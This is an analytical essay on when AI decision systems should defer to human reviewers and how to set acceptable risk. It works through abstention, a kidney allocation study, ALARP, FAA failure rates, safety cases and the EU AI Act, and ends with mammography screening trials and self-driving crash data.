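*Learning to defer* takes account of who receives the referred cases. Developers train the system on records of both the correct answers and the experts' decisions, so that it learns where the experts do better. If it is 85% sure about a patient and doctors are right about 95% of similar patients, it should usually defer. If it is 60% sure and doctors are right only 55% of the time, a referral would take time and make a correct decision less likely. Doku describes a method by Mozannar and Sontag whose division of cases between system and experts approaches the best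 possible one as training data grows. This result does not limit the error rate of a system trained on a few thousand cases. The method also relies on the experts remaining as accurate as they were in the records.

### The kidney allocation study

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) combines abstention with interpretable models in a study of donated kidneys. In the United States, nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors are never transplanted. The organisation handling a kidney offers it to patients in order of priority, and a kidney that many transplant centres refuse may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. The organisation can skip down the list to place a kidney quickly, but this is unfair to the patients it passes over, so it should skip them only when the kidney is likely to go to waste.

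The researchers predicted whether someone would accept each kidney within the first 100 offers. They set a penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the normal list and 0.5 for skipping the list needlessly. If p is the probability of early acceptance, the expected penalty is 1 − p for using the normal list and 0.5p for skipping it. These are equal when p is 2/3, so using the normal list is better only when p is above 2/3.

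They used two sets of readable rules. One was a decision tree, which sorts the kidneys into groups. The other was 80 rules extracted from a random forest, which is too large to read whole. They then took 21,573 kidneys that they had not used to build the models and calculated the share of each group that had an early taker, with a 99% confidence interval. A model could recommend an action only if the whole interval was above or below 2/3. When a kidney matched several of the 80 rules, all of them had to support the same action.

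One group in the tree contains kidneys with very poor quality scores, heavy scarring and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3.2% to 6.7%, so the tree recommends skipping the list. Another group has good quality scores but some scar tissue. Its interval runs from 48.6% to 71.0%, which includes 2/3, so the tree abstains. The combined system defers a case if both models abstain or recommend opposite actions.

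On 21,574 test kidneys, the readable rules resolved 93.5% of cases and deferred 6.5%. Accuracy was 0.788 for the tree alone, 0.801 for the full random forest, 0.802 for the combined system and 0.815 for the opaque model, XGBoost. XGBoost decided the deferred cases in place of a human reviewer, and its decisions count towards the 0.802. The study therefore shows how well readable rules work when an opaque model handles the deferred cases, but not how well they would work with doctors, who might know more than the model or might be tired and in a hurry.

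The results differ greatly between kinds of case:

| Basis of the decision | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the readable rules | Accuracy of XGBoost on the same kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models recommended the same action | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree made a recommendation | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the forest's rules made one | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

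For almost four kidneys in five, using readable rules barely reduces accuracy. But when only the tree made a recommendation, it was right 56.5% of the time, despite its 99% intervals, because an interval describes the average of a group. In one group, the interval for the share of kidneys that find an early taker runs from 49.9% to 66.3%. All of it is below the 2/3 threshold, so the tree recommends skipping the list, even though most of these kidneys may not need to skip it. Given how the two kinds of error were weighted, skipping is still the better choice on average. A coordinator who sees "99%" beside the recommendation could easily think that it is almost certainly right for this kidney.

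XGBoost was also more accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those where only one model made a recommendation, so some of the cases the system decided were harder than those it deferred. Pollack and colleagues suggest that the deferred cases may suffer more from a lack of data, which a more complex model can partly overcome, and the others more from noise. They also tried a stricter version that acts only when both models agree. It deferred 20.6% of kidneys, and its average cost was 3.1% higher than XGBoost's, compared with 9.1% for the main version. The improvement came from giving XGBoost more of the decisions, so a hospital that defers to human reviewers can't assume it would see the same improvement.

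The accuracy gap looks more serious when counted in kidneys. Of 2,738 kidneys that had reasonable quality scores but went unused, the readable system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost would have flagged 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the additional 159 would have been transplanted, because a flagged kidney still needs someone to accept it.

Abstention also reflected uncertainty about what transplant centres had done, rather than what they should have done. The researchers used a language model to compare 113 rules with the medical literature. It marked 62 to keep, 43 for doctors to review and 8 for considering the opposite action. Six of those 8 concerned kidneys with signs of sudden injury, which centres have often refused although recent studies suggest that the injury alone need not shorten the life of a transplant. The rules still recommended skipping the list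 for these kidneys because each group's whole interval lay below 2/3, even though about half the kidneys in some of the groups had been accepted early. No clinician has validated this audit, and the researchers had encouraged the language model to be permissive, so its results are only suggestions. But doctors could check 113 rules in a few days, which they could not do with XGBoost.

### Confident mistakes after conditions change

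Abstention can't prevent errors that a system makes with confidence, and distribution shift produces many of them. Doku trained a model on older film ratings and tested it on newer ones, using the number of past ratings to measure confidence. Refusing the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but refusing 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than with no refusals. Doku attributes this to changes in people's tastes, after which a long rating history doesn't help. Using disagreement among five models to choose which 25% to refuse worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

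The same problem seen with film ratings could arise in a hospital. A system with 50,000 records of patients with a certain cough would diagnose that cough with high confidence, and its confidence would stay high after a new virus began causing the same cough.

The kidney study may be vulnerable too. The share of kidneys with an early taker fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. The researchers divided donors between the training and test data at random, so both contained the same mix of years. If 72% of a group had early takers when the researchers built the rules, and the rate then fell by another 14 points, the rules would still confidently leave the group on the normal list even though it now belonged below the threshold. The models use the year as an input, but this gives them no information about years outside the training data.

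The hospital's tests on outside data should therefore cover the threshold too. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026), a model that predicted which forecasts would go wrong did worse on a new collection of data, but recovered much of the loss after further training on 30% of the earlier forecasts from that collection. Once the system is in use, the hospital should also send reviewers a random sample of the cases it answers, because reviewers who see only the cases it refers will not find the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

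### Groups that the system refers more often

Systems that can decline to decide rarely defer all kinds of cases at the same rate. Pollack and colleagues' system deferred 16.0% of kidneys with quality scores between 60 and 70 on a scale of 100, compared with 6.5% overall, because very good and very bad kidneys are easier to judge. That pattern is reasonable, but the size of a patient group can also affect how often its members' cases are deferred.

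Suppose a hospital uses the same 2/3 threshold and 99% intervals, and the true rate is 75% in each of two groups. With 2,000 past patients in the first group, the interval runs from about 72% to 77%, and the system answers. With 100 in the second, it runs from about 62% to 84%, and the system refers every new patient in that group to a person. Members of the smaller group always have to wait, even though they are no harder to judge. Whether this harms them depends on what a referral involves. A careful doctor's attention may be better than a quick automatic answer, but waiting three more weeks for a benefit payment is plainly worse.

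The opposite pattern, when the system is overconfident about a group, is more dangerous. It will answer for those patients as often as for anyone else but be wrong more often, and they will get no extra checks. The hospital should measure coverage and the error rate among answered cases for each group it can identify. For the hidden groups, it has to rely on the random sample.

### Overloaded reviewers and harmful delays

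A system that refers some cases to reviewers should be judged by the total number of mistakes they make together. Suppose the opaque system makes 4,000 ordinary errors in 100,000 decisions, and 2,200 of them are in the 10,000 cases where its confidence is lowest. Referring those cases to doctors leaves 1,800 errors in the other 90,000. If the doctors get 15% of the referred cases wrong, they add 1,500 errors, for a total of 3,300. If they are so overloaded that they get 25% wrong, they add 2,500, and the total is 4,300, more than if the system had decided every case. If they merely approve the system's tentative answers, the total stays at 4,000.

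Catastrophic failures need the same count. If the system is most confident about patients who look healthy, nearly all of its 20 catastrophic failures may be among the cases it answers. A patient with a tearing aorta and normal blood pressure could easily be one of these failures.

At ten minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take about 1,670 hours a year, or one full-time job. Doku's pathway system would need far more staff time, since at 86% accuracy it leaves 92% of cases to staff. A hospital with a fixed number of reviewers can set the threshold to match their capacity. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping referrals below a set limit. In Chow's rule, a longer queue raises d, so the system should answer more cases itself when reviewers are busy. But if the limit forces it to answer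 cases it would get dangerously wrong, the hospital needs more reviewers or a better system.

Waiting can also cause harm. In Pollack and colleagues' data, 20.4% of all kidneys were discarded, compared with 58.5% of those not accepted for anyone in the first 100 places on the list. Part of the difference arises because the worst kidneys are left over. But kidneys also deteriorate while people deliberate, so a referral that takes hours could waste an organ that a quick and slightly worse decision would have saved.

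*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for referral varies from case to case. An emergency department needs this flexibility. If a specialist can look at a suspected stroke within two minutes, the system should refer the case whenever it has significant doubt. If the nearest specialist is an hour away and the delay would do 40% as much harm as a wrong answer, the system should refer only when its confidence is below 60%. When the delay would do more than half as much harm as an error, a system with two possible answers should always give the more likely one, with a warning about how unsure it is.

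The hospital also has to decide what happens to patients until a reviewer arrives. Keeping them in the department is the natural default when they might otherwise go home. But if 10,000 referred patients a year each wait two hours, they occupy more than two beds around the clock, and some people who need those beds will be sicker than the patients in them.

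## Setting the acceptable risk of failure for a particular use

Even when doctors review the doubtful cases, the hospital's system will sometimes send home a patient who dies. Somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. Regulators of factories, pipelines and aircraft have long made decisions like this, and four of their methods could help. The hospital could set a numerical limit on the risk, keep reducing it until further effort would be out of proportion to the benefit, compare the system with what it replaces, or use a safety case to set out the argument that the system is safe enough. To keep the sums simple, the examples below count every catastrophic failure as a death.

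### Numerical limits

The UK's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker is unacceptable in all but exceptional cases. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others impose the risk on them. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Anything in between is tolerable only if the organisation has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (UKOPA, 2026) shows that pipeline operators still use these figures.

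To use the limits, the hospital multiplies a system's failure rate per decision by the number of decisions it makes about one person in a year. A patient who comes once a year faces a risk of 1 in 5,000 from the opaque system, which is twice the limit, and 1 in 20,000 from the interpretable model, which is in the middle band. But a patient who comes four times a year faces a risk of 1 in 5,000 even from the interpretable model. If the hospital instead divided the opaque system's 20 deaths by the 500,000 people living nearby, the calculated risk would fall to 1 in 25,000 and the system would seem to meet the limit.

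HSE faced the same problem with domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, an average risk below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took firm action, because tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk than average. The hospital should likewise calculate the risk for its most exposed patients.

The upper limit is lenient, since HSE derived it from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000, construction killed about 1 worker in 21,000, far fewer than the 1 in 1,000 that the limit allows. HSE has a separate limit for large accidents at industrial sites, under which the chance of an event that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns against applying this figure to very different risks, but the figure gives some idea of how much worse the earlier example of a faulty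 update, which caused 400 catastrophes once in 20 years, would be than what Britain accepts from a chemical plant.

Aviation ties the limit to the severity of the failure. The current US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration, gives these rates for each kind of failure:

| Class of failure | Typical effect on passengers | Highest rate per flight hour |
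|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, which gives the figure of one in a billion. A hospital that copied this figure would be copying an assumption about how many such failure conditions an aircraft has. It would also be using the wrong severity class, because a wrong discharge kills one patient, which is closer to the FAA's hazardous class.

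The FAA treats the rates as guidelines and generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is rare enough. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A hospital could adopt this rule more easily than the rates. If the system discharges patients on its own, one wrong output can kill a patient. Having a doctor also examine each patient means that both the system and the doctor would have to be wrong, but this adds little protection if the doctor has stopped checking the system's advice.

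Any fixed limit ignores the risk of the alternative. Suppose the hospital's doctors, working alone, wrongly send home 30 patients in 100,000 who then die. That rate, 1 in 3,333, is worse than either system's. Rejecting the opaque system for exceeding 1 in 10,000 would then leave patients with doctors who exceed the limit by more. Limits make most sense for a danger that an organisation creates, such as an explosion at its plant, whereas the hospital is trying to find a torn aorta it did not cause.

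### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the hospital has done what it reasonably can to reduce it. The English Court of Appeal set the test for this in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. As HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, this differs from an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under the gross disproportion test, a measure can cost several times what it is worth and still be compulsory. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

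The hospital would begin with established good practice, which it must follow whatever a cost-benefit analysis shows. A new technology may have little established practice, so the hospital would also list further measures and estimate the cost of each and how many deaths it would prevent. It would then divide the cost per death prevented by the official value of preventing a death, which UKOPA puts at about £2.5 million in 2025 prices. If the result exceeds a certain factor, the hospital may leave the measure out. HSE has no formula for this factor, but describes rules of thumb of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA recommends 10 to any member company that has not set its own.

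Suppose the hospital has installed the interpretable model, which leaves 5 deaths a year, and is considering three more precautions. The costs and effects are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented | Divided by £2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review the 10,000 least certain cases | £150,000 | 1 | £150,000 | 0.06 |
| Doctors also review the other 90,000 cases | £1.35 million | 0.1 | £13.5 million | 5.4 |
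| Every patient has a scan before going home | £18 million | 0.5 | £36 million | 14.4 |

A risk of 1 in 20,000 per visit is near the top of the middle band, so the factor should be close to 10. The hospital must clearly review the least certain cases, and it must also review all the others, even though this costs over five times what it is worth. It may refuse the scans, but without much confidence, because HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that the inputs to such a calculation can be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, and the scans' cost-to-benefit ratio of 14.4 exceeds 10 by much less than that. To justify refusing them, the hospital would have to show that its estimates already erred on the side of safety.

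The same test applies to the choice of model. Replacing the opaque system with the interpretable one prevents 15 deaths, a benefit valued at £37.5 million. The 2,000 additional ordinary errors would have to cost the hospital £187,500 each for the total cost to be ten times the benefit. Harm to the patients who suffer those errors is subtracted from the benefit, because HSE counts only the organisation's own costs as costs. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* makes the same subtraction when a measure moves risk onto other people. For instance, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank may protect the neighbours but endanger the workers who change the drums.

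The method gives rare disasters less weight than people might expect. HSE's checklist describes a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing that danger over the plant's 25 years is worth only £9,283 at 2003 values, because the expected number of deaths is 0.005. Only the factor gives the disaster more weight than its expected loss. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

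The test also works badly for an organisation with a fixed budget. HSE says that when it considers whether a railway operator should invest in safety, it can't ask whether the National Health Service would spend the money better. But a hospital has to ask whether its money would do more good on other treatments. If those treatments prevent one death for every £2.5 million, the £1.35 million for reviewing the other 90,000 cases would prevent 0.54 deaths if spent on them, compared with 0.1 if spent on the reviews. The hospital therefore has a good ethical reason to use a factor close to 1, but a company that sells the system and would pay for precautions out of its profits does not.

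### Comparison with what the system replaces

Under a comparator rule, the test is whether people would be better off with the system than without it. HSE follows a version of this rule when it proposes new safety law, which should maintain or improve standards. French railway engineers have a more formal version, GAMAB, which requires a new transport system to be "globally at least as good" as an equivalent existing one. "Globally" means that one kind of accident may increase if the total risk does not.

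Suppose the hospital's doctors, working alone, make 5,000 ordinary errors and 30 fatal ones in 100,000 decisions. The opaque system makes 4,000 and 20, so it is better on both counts. The interpretable model makes only 5 fatal errors but 6,000 ordinary ones. A rule that allowed no increase in any kind of error would reject it, even though it would save 25 lives. A rule about total harm would accept it if a death is more than 40 times as bad as an ordinary error, which it surely is. Both systems then pass, so the hospital can conclude from the comparator rule that either is better than nothing, but not which to buy.

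The result also depends on which human the system has to beat. For self-driving vehicles, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent human drivers", a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. For the hospital, the best doctor in the country would be too strict a standard, because few of its patients would ever see her. The fairest comparison is with the care the patient would otherwise get, which at 3 a.m. may mean a tired junior doctor. But a hospital that has cut its night staff should not benefit from the low standard it created. If it could afford to have a senior doctor on call, the system should have to beat that too. It should also have to beat doctors using the other system, since that is a real alternative.

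The hospital has good reason to require that a system beat the doctors by a margin, because the measured failure rates are uncertain and one software fault can repeat across many hospitals. If the hospital required half the doctors' rate of fatal errors, the limit would be 15 per 100,000, and only the interpretable model would pass. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit takes about 20,000 cases without a failure, whereas showing that it merely beats the doctors takes 10,000. While the hospital gathers the extra cases, patients continue to die from mistakes that the system would have prevented.

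An opaque system that fails fewer patients than doctors do may still fail some whom the doctors would have caught. Of the 20 patients whom the system fails, suppose the doctors would also have failed 12 but caught the other 8. Compared with the doctors, the system then saves 18 patients and loses 8. If nobody could have predicted which patients these would be, installing the system lowered everyone's risk, and the exchange seems fair. It is much less fair if all 8 have the same rare condition. The hospital should then keep patients with that condition on the old arrangement, if it can identify them.

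New kinds of failure also deserve extra caution at first. Hospitals have built their safeguards around human mistakes, so a nurse may know to question a discharge at the end of a long shift, but no one expects the software to miss a fracture that any medical student could see. This is a reason to start small and watch closely, but not to count a death from an unfamiliar cause as worse than one from a familiar cause.

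The main weakness of comparator rules is that they require knowing how often current practice fails. Many hospitals don't know how often their doctors wrongly send patients home, because some of those patients die elsewhere. A comparison also takes current care as the baseline, so a bad system can pass where that care is terrible.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It can be combined with the other methods, because its main claim will usually be that the system meets a limit, that no further precaution is reasonably practicable, or that patients are safer than before. British pipeline law requires something similar. Before finishing the design of a dangerous pipeline, an operator must produce a document showing that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated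 the risks, and made adequate arrangements for managing safety and for audits.

The authors of a safety case start with the main claim, divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence to each. They also record their assumptions and anything that would make the evidence invalid. For the hospital's systems, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for the interpretable model | Evidence for the opaque system |
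|---|---|---|
| Nobody with very low blood pressure goes home on the system's advice | A calculation from the model's curves that covers every possible record | A separate rule that blocks such discharges |
| The system misses few dangerous conditions | Results on 300 past patients who had them | The same test |
| Doubtful cases reach a doctor in time | Coverage, errors among answered cases, and waiting times | The same measurements |
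| Doctors catch many of the remaining mistakes | A trial in which they saw the rules and some wrong advice | The same trial with the output and any post hoc explanation |

Being able to read a model's workings helps most with the first claim. A simple rule placed around an opaque system can sometimes provide the same guarantee, but only against dangers that somebody has thought of. Reading a model may also reveal unexpected ones, such as the asthma rule. The second claim needs testing whether or not the model is readable.

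If a system can abstain, its safety case needs to cover only the answers the system gives, but it must also include evidence about the people who take the other cases. Under FAA guidance, when an aircraft's safety depends on the crew responding to a warning, the manufacturer should verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible at present to calculate the probability of crew errors. Readers should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that assumes doctors will catch 99% of the system's mistakes, unless a trial supports the figure.

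Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because people can give it an unlimited variety of inputs. But the hospital can restrict its safety case to adults in its own emergency department, with records in a fixed format. It would need a new case before using the system on children.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since the type had flown for over 30 years. The best remedy is an independent reviewer who tries to prove the case wrong. Such review may still be rare in AI research. In a pilot sample of ten papers on AI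 alignment, which aims to keep AI systems' behaviour compatible with human values, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny and he coded it alone, so the true share could well be above zero, but it is unlikely to be large.

### What the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines parts of these methods for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. It must judge that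 the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it set in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient standard after seeing the results.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The system should also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

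Neither article sets a numerical threshold, defines sufficient accuracy, or requires a provider to prefer an interpretable model. "Technically feasible" seems stricter than the British test because it doesn't mention cost, but a provider still has to decide when a risk is acceptable, with little guidance from the Act. If the hospital built the system itself, it could satisfy Article 9 with any of the four methods. If it bought the system, the duty would fall on the supplier, who may judge acceptable risk differently.

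An amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts. A hospital that buys a system before then can still ask the supplier for the same evidence in the contract. It makes sense to ask early because turning down a system costs less than removing one that a whole department depends on. HSE applies similar reasoning in its planning advice, which is stricter about new housing near a chemical plant than about existing housing because refusing permission costs far less than making an occupied estate safe.

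### A procedure for one case

Whoever approves a system for a particular use can answer the following questions on a single page. The examples are for the hospital's interpretable model.

1. **Who bears the harm?** Name the people who could die or suffer serious harm, and calculate the yearly risk for the most exposed group as well as the average. Here that group is patients who visit often or have rare conditions. If the people at risk gain nothing from the system, set a stricter limit.

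2. **Did they consent?** HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. An emergency patient has little real choice, so the hospital should use the public limit and offer a doctor's assessment to anyone who asks for one.

3. **Can the harm be undone?** A death can't. The less reversible the harm and the more uncertain its probability, the more the decision should depend on how bad the harm would be. The hospital should then require a larger margin over the present arrangement.

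4. **How fast will someone notice?** A hidden fault does damage for as long as it stays hidden. In one of the FAA's examples, a part fails 4 times in a million hours and inspectors check it every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is broken without anyone knowing reaches 4 in 1,000, above the permitted 1 in 1,000. Checking it every 250 hours would bring the chance down to the limit. The hospital could phone a random sample of discharged patients after two days, and match its records with death registrations every month.

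5. **What is the alternative?** Compare the system with the care patients get now, with the best other system, and with any affordable improvement to present care. List the patients who would be worse off, even if the total improves.

6. **Who signs?** It should be a named person who has the power to stop the system and who will answer for the result, such as the medical director. The supplier can provide evidence but should not approve its own product. An independent reviewer should sign a separate statement of the strongest remaining objection.

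7. **What triggers withdrawal?** Decide this before the first patient. If the model really causes 5 deaths in 100,000 decisions a year, there is only about a 3% chance of 10 or more in one year. If the true rate is 20, reaching 10 is almost certain and would take about six months. The hospital could therefore suspend the system at the tenth death in any year. It should suspend it after a single case if the safety case had ruled that case out, for example if the model sends home a patient whose record shows very low blood pressure.

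## Breast screening, self-driving cars and credit as worked cases

The hospital could answer its seven questions on one page, but the answers differ considerably between uses. An opaque system for reading mammograms has been tested in a randomised trial of over 100,000 women. Driverless taxis have a good crash record, but they haven't yet driven enough miles to establish how often they cause deaths. Lenders have to tell rejected applicants why they were refused, which is difficult if nobody knows the reason.

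### Breast screening

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis which found that the second reader detects about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so an AI system that could safely do some of this reading would be valuable.

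The AI systems that detect cancer on these scans are deep neural networks. The closest measurement of the accuracy gap is for a related task, predicting who will develop cancer in the next few years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built a partly interpretable version of an opaque model called Mirai. A neural network still processes the images, but the risk score depends on how much the left and right breasts differ at each location, which a radiologist can check by looking. On mammograms from 81,824 patients, the partly interpretable version had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the AUCs were 0.66 and 0.71. Rudin co-wrote the paper, so the gap is unlikely to come from a lack of effort to make the interpretable version accurate. The gap could be larger or smaller for detection.

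The Swedish trial, MASAI, used an opaque system named Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the scan without marks and could then see marks on the suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

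Lång and colleagues reported what happened to the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The system gave no score for the other 306 women, whose scans went to ordinary double reading. The 490 scans in its top category contained 136 cancers, more than half of the total.

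The researchers wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to look harder when they knew it was high-risk. False positives stayed level, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the system once they believe it is safe.

In the full trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025), radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). They also needed 44% fewer readings with AI. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, against 45 in the other group, and doctors often can't tell which of these are dangerous. About half of the extra cancers of this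 kind were high-grade and none were of the lowest grade, which is reassuring.

A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The organisers had decided in advance that AI would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, so it passed narrowly.

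Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes the trial's result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. But the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and a European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the trial did not have the power to show superiority. If the true rates are the ones observed, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

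The trial was also far too small and too short to compare deaths from breast cancer, and it couldn't rule out a rare, systematic blind spot. Suppose 1 woman in 10,000 has an unusual kind of tumour to which the system always gives a low score. About five women in the AI group would have had one. If a second radiologist would have caught three of them, the AI group would have had three more interval cancers in addition to roughly 80, and nobody would have noticed the increase. The organisers didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't check whether the system missed more cancers in particular racial or ethnic groups. The trial used one Swedish reading centre, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

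Other hospitals can't assume they will get the same results. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system in the British health service. On scans from 2015 and 2016, it detected 54% of cancers, including those found only later, while the first human reader detected 44%. The researchers then ran it silently on new patients at two screening services in 2023, using a threshold chosen from the older scans. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC was still 0.98, so, as with the hip-fracture detector, it still ranked cases well but the threshold no longer suited the new patients. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

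In a simulation from the same study, screening with the AI as second reader caught 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but missed 40 that they had caught. Most cancers in both groups were high-risk. The exchange seems fair as long as nobody can predict who the 40 patients will be.

Abstention works well here, because a scan the system can't handle goes to two radiologists as before. How often this happens varies a lot. Transpara failed to score 0.8% of scans in MASAI, but in a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, a different system left out 10.4% under its exclusion criteria. An old software fault also kept the images of 29.1% of the women from reaching the system. A programme that has already let half its radiologists go would have trouble reading that many additional scans.

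A woman being screened is owed no more explanation than a patient having a brain scan for a stroke, so London's argument for choosing accuracy over explainability applies. MASAI is the kind of trial he asked for, and the case is stronger because radiologists made every decision to recall. British screening software requires staff to enter a reason for each recall, but Google's system doesn't supply one.

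The evidence supports using an opaque reader as MASAI did, with at least one radiologist looking at every scan and a threshold checked on the programme's own recent patients. The case for letting the system clear women alone is weaker. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026) reports a Spanish trial of 31,301 women in which no human read the low-risk scans under the AI strategy. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. But 14.8% more women were recalled, which failed the trial's own standard for recalls.

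### Self-driving cars

Nobody offers an interpretable self-driving car that drives as well as the opaque ones. Engineers can write readable rules about speed limits and stopping distances, but the car needs neural networks to recognise a cyclist in the rain. The realistic alternative to an opaque self-driving car is a human driver, so the accuracy gap is the difference in crashes per mile between the two.

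Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent than for human drivers in the same areas. The 95% interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were few such crashes. Injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%. This was the largest reduction among the eleven types of crash, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

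Outside researchers have since found much the same, which helps because a company's study of its own product deserves some suspicion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, found that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting the sort of crash that people normally report to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), injury crashes were 81% lower. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the Waymos did slightly worse than people, on a small sample.

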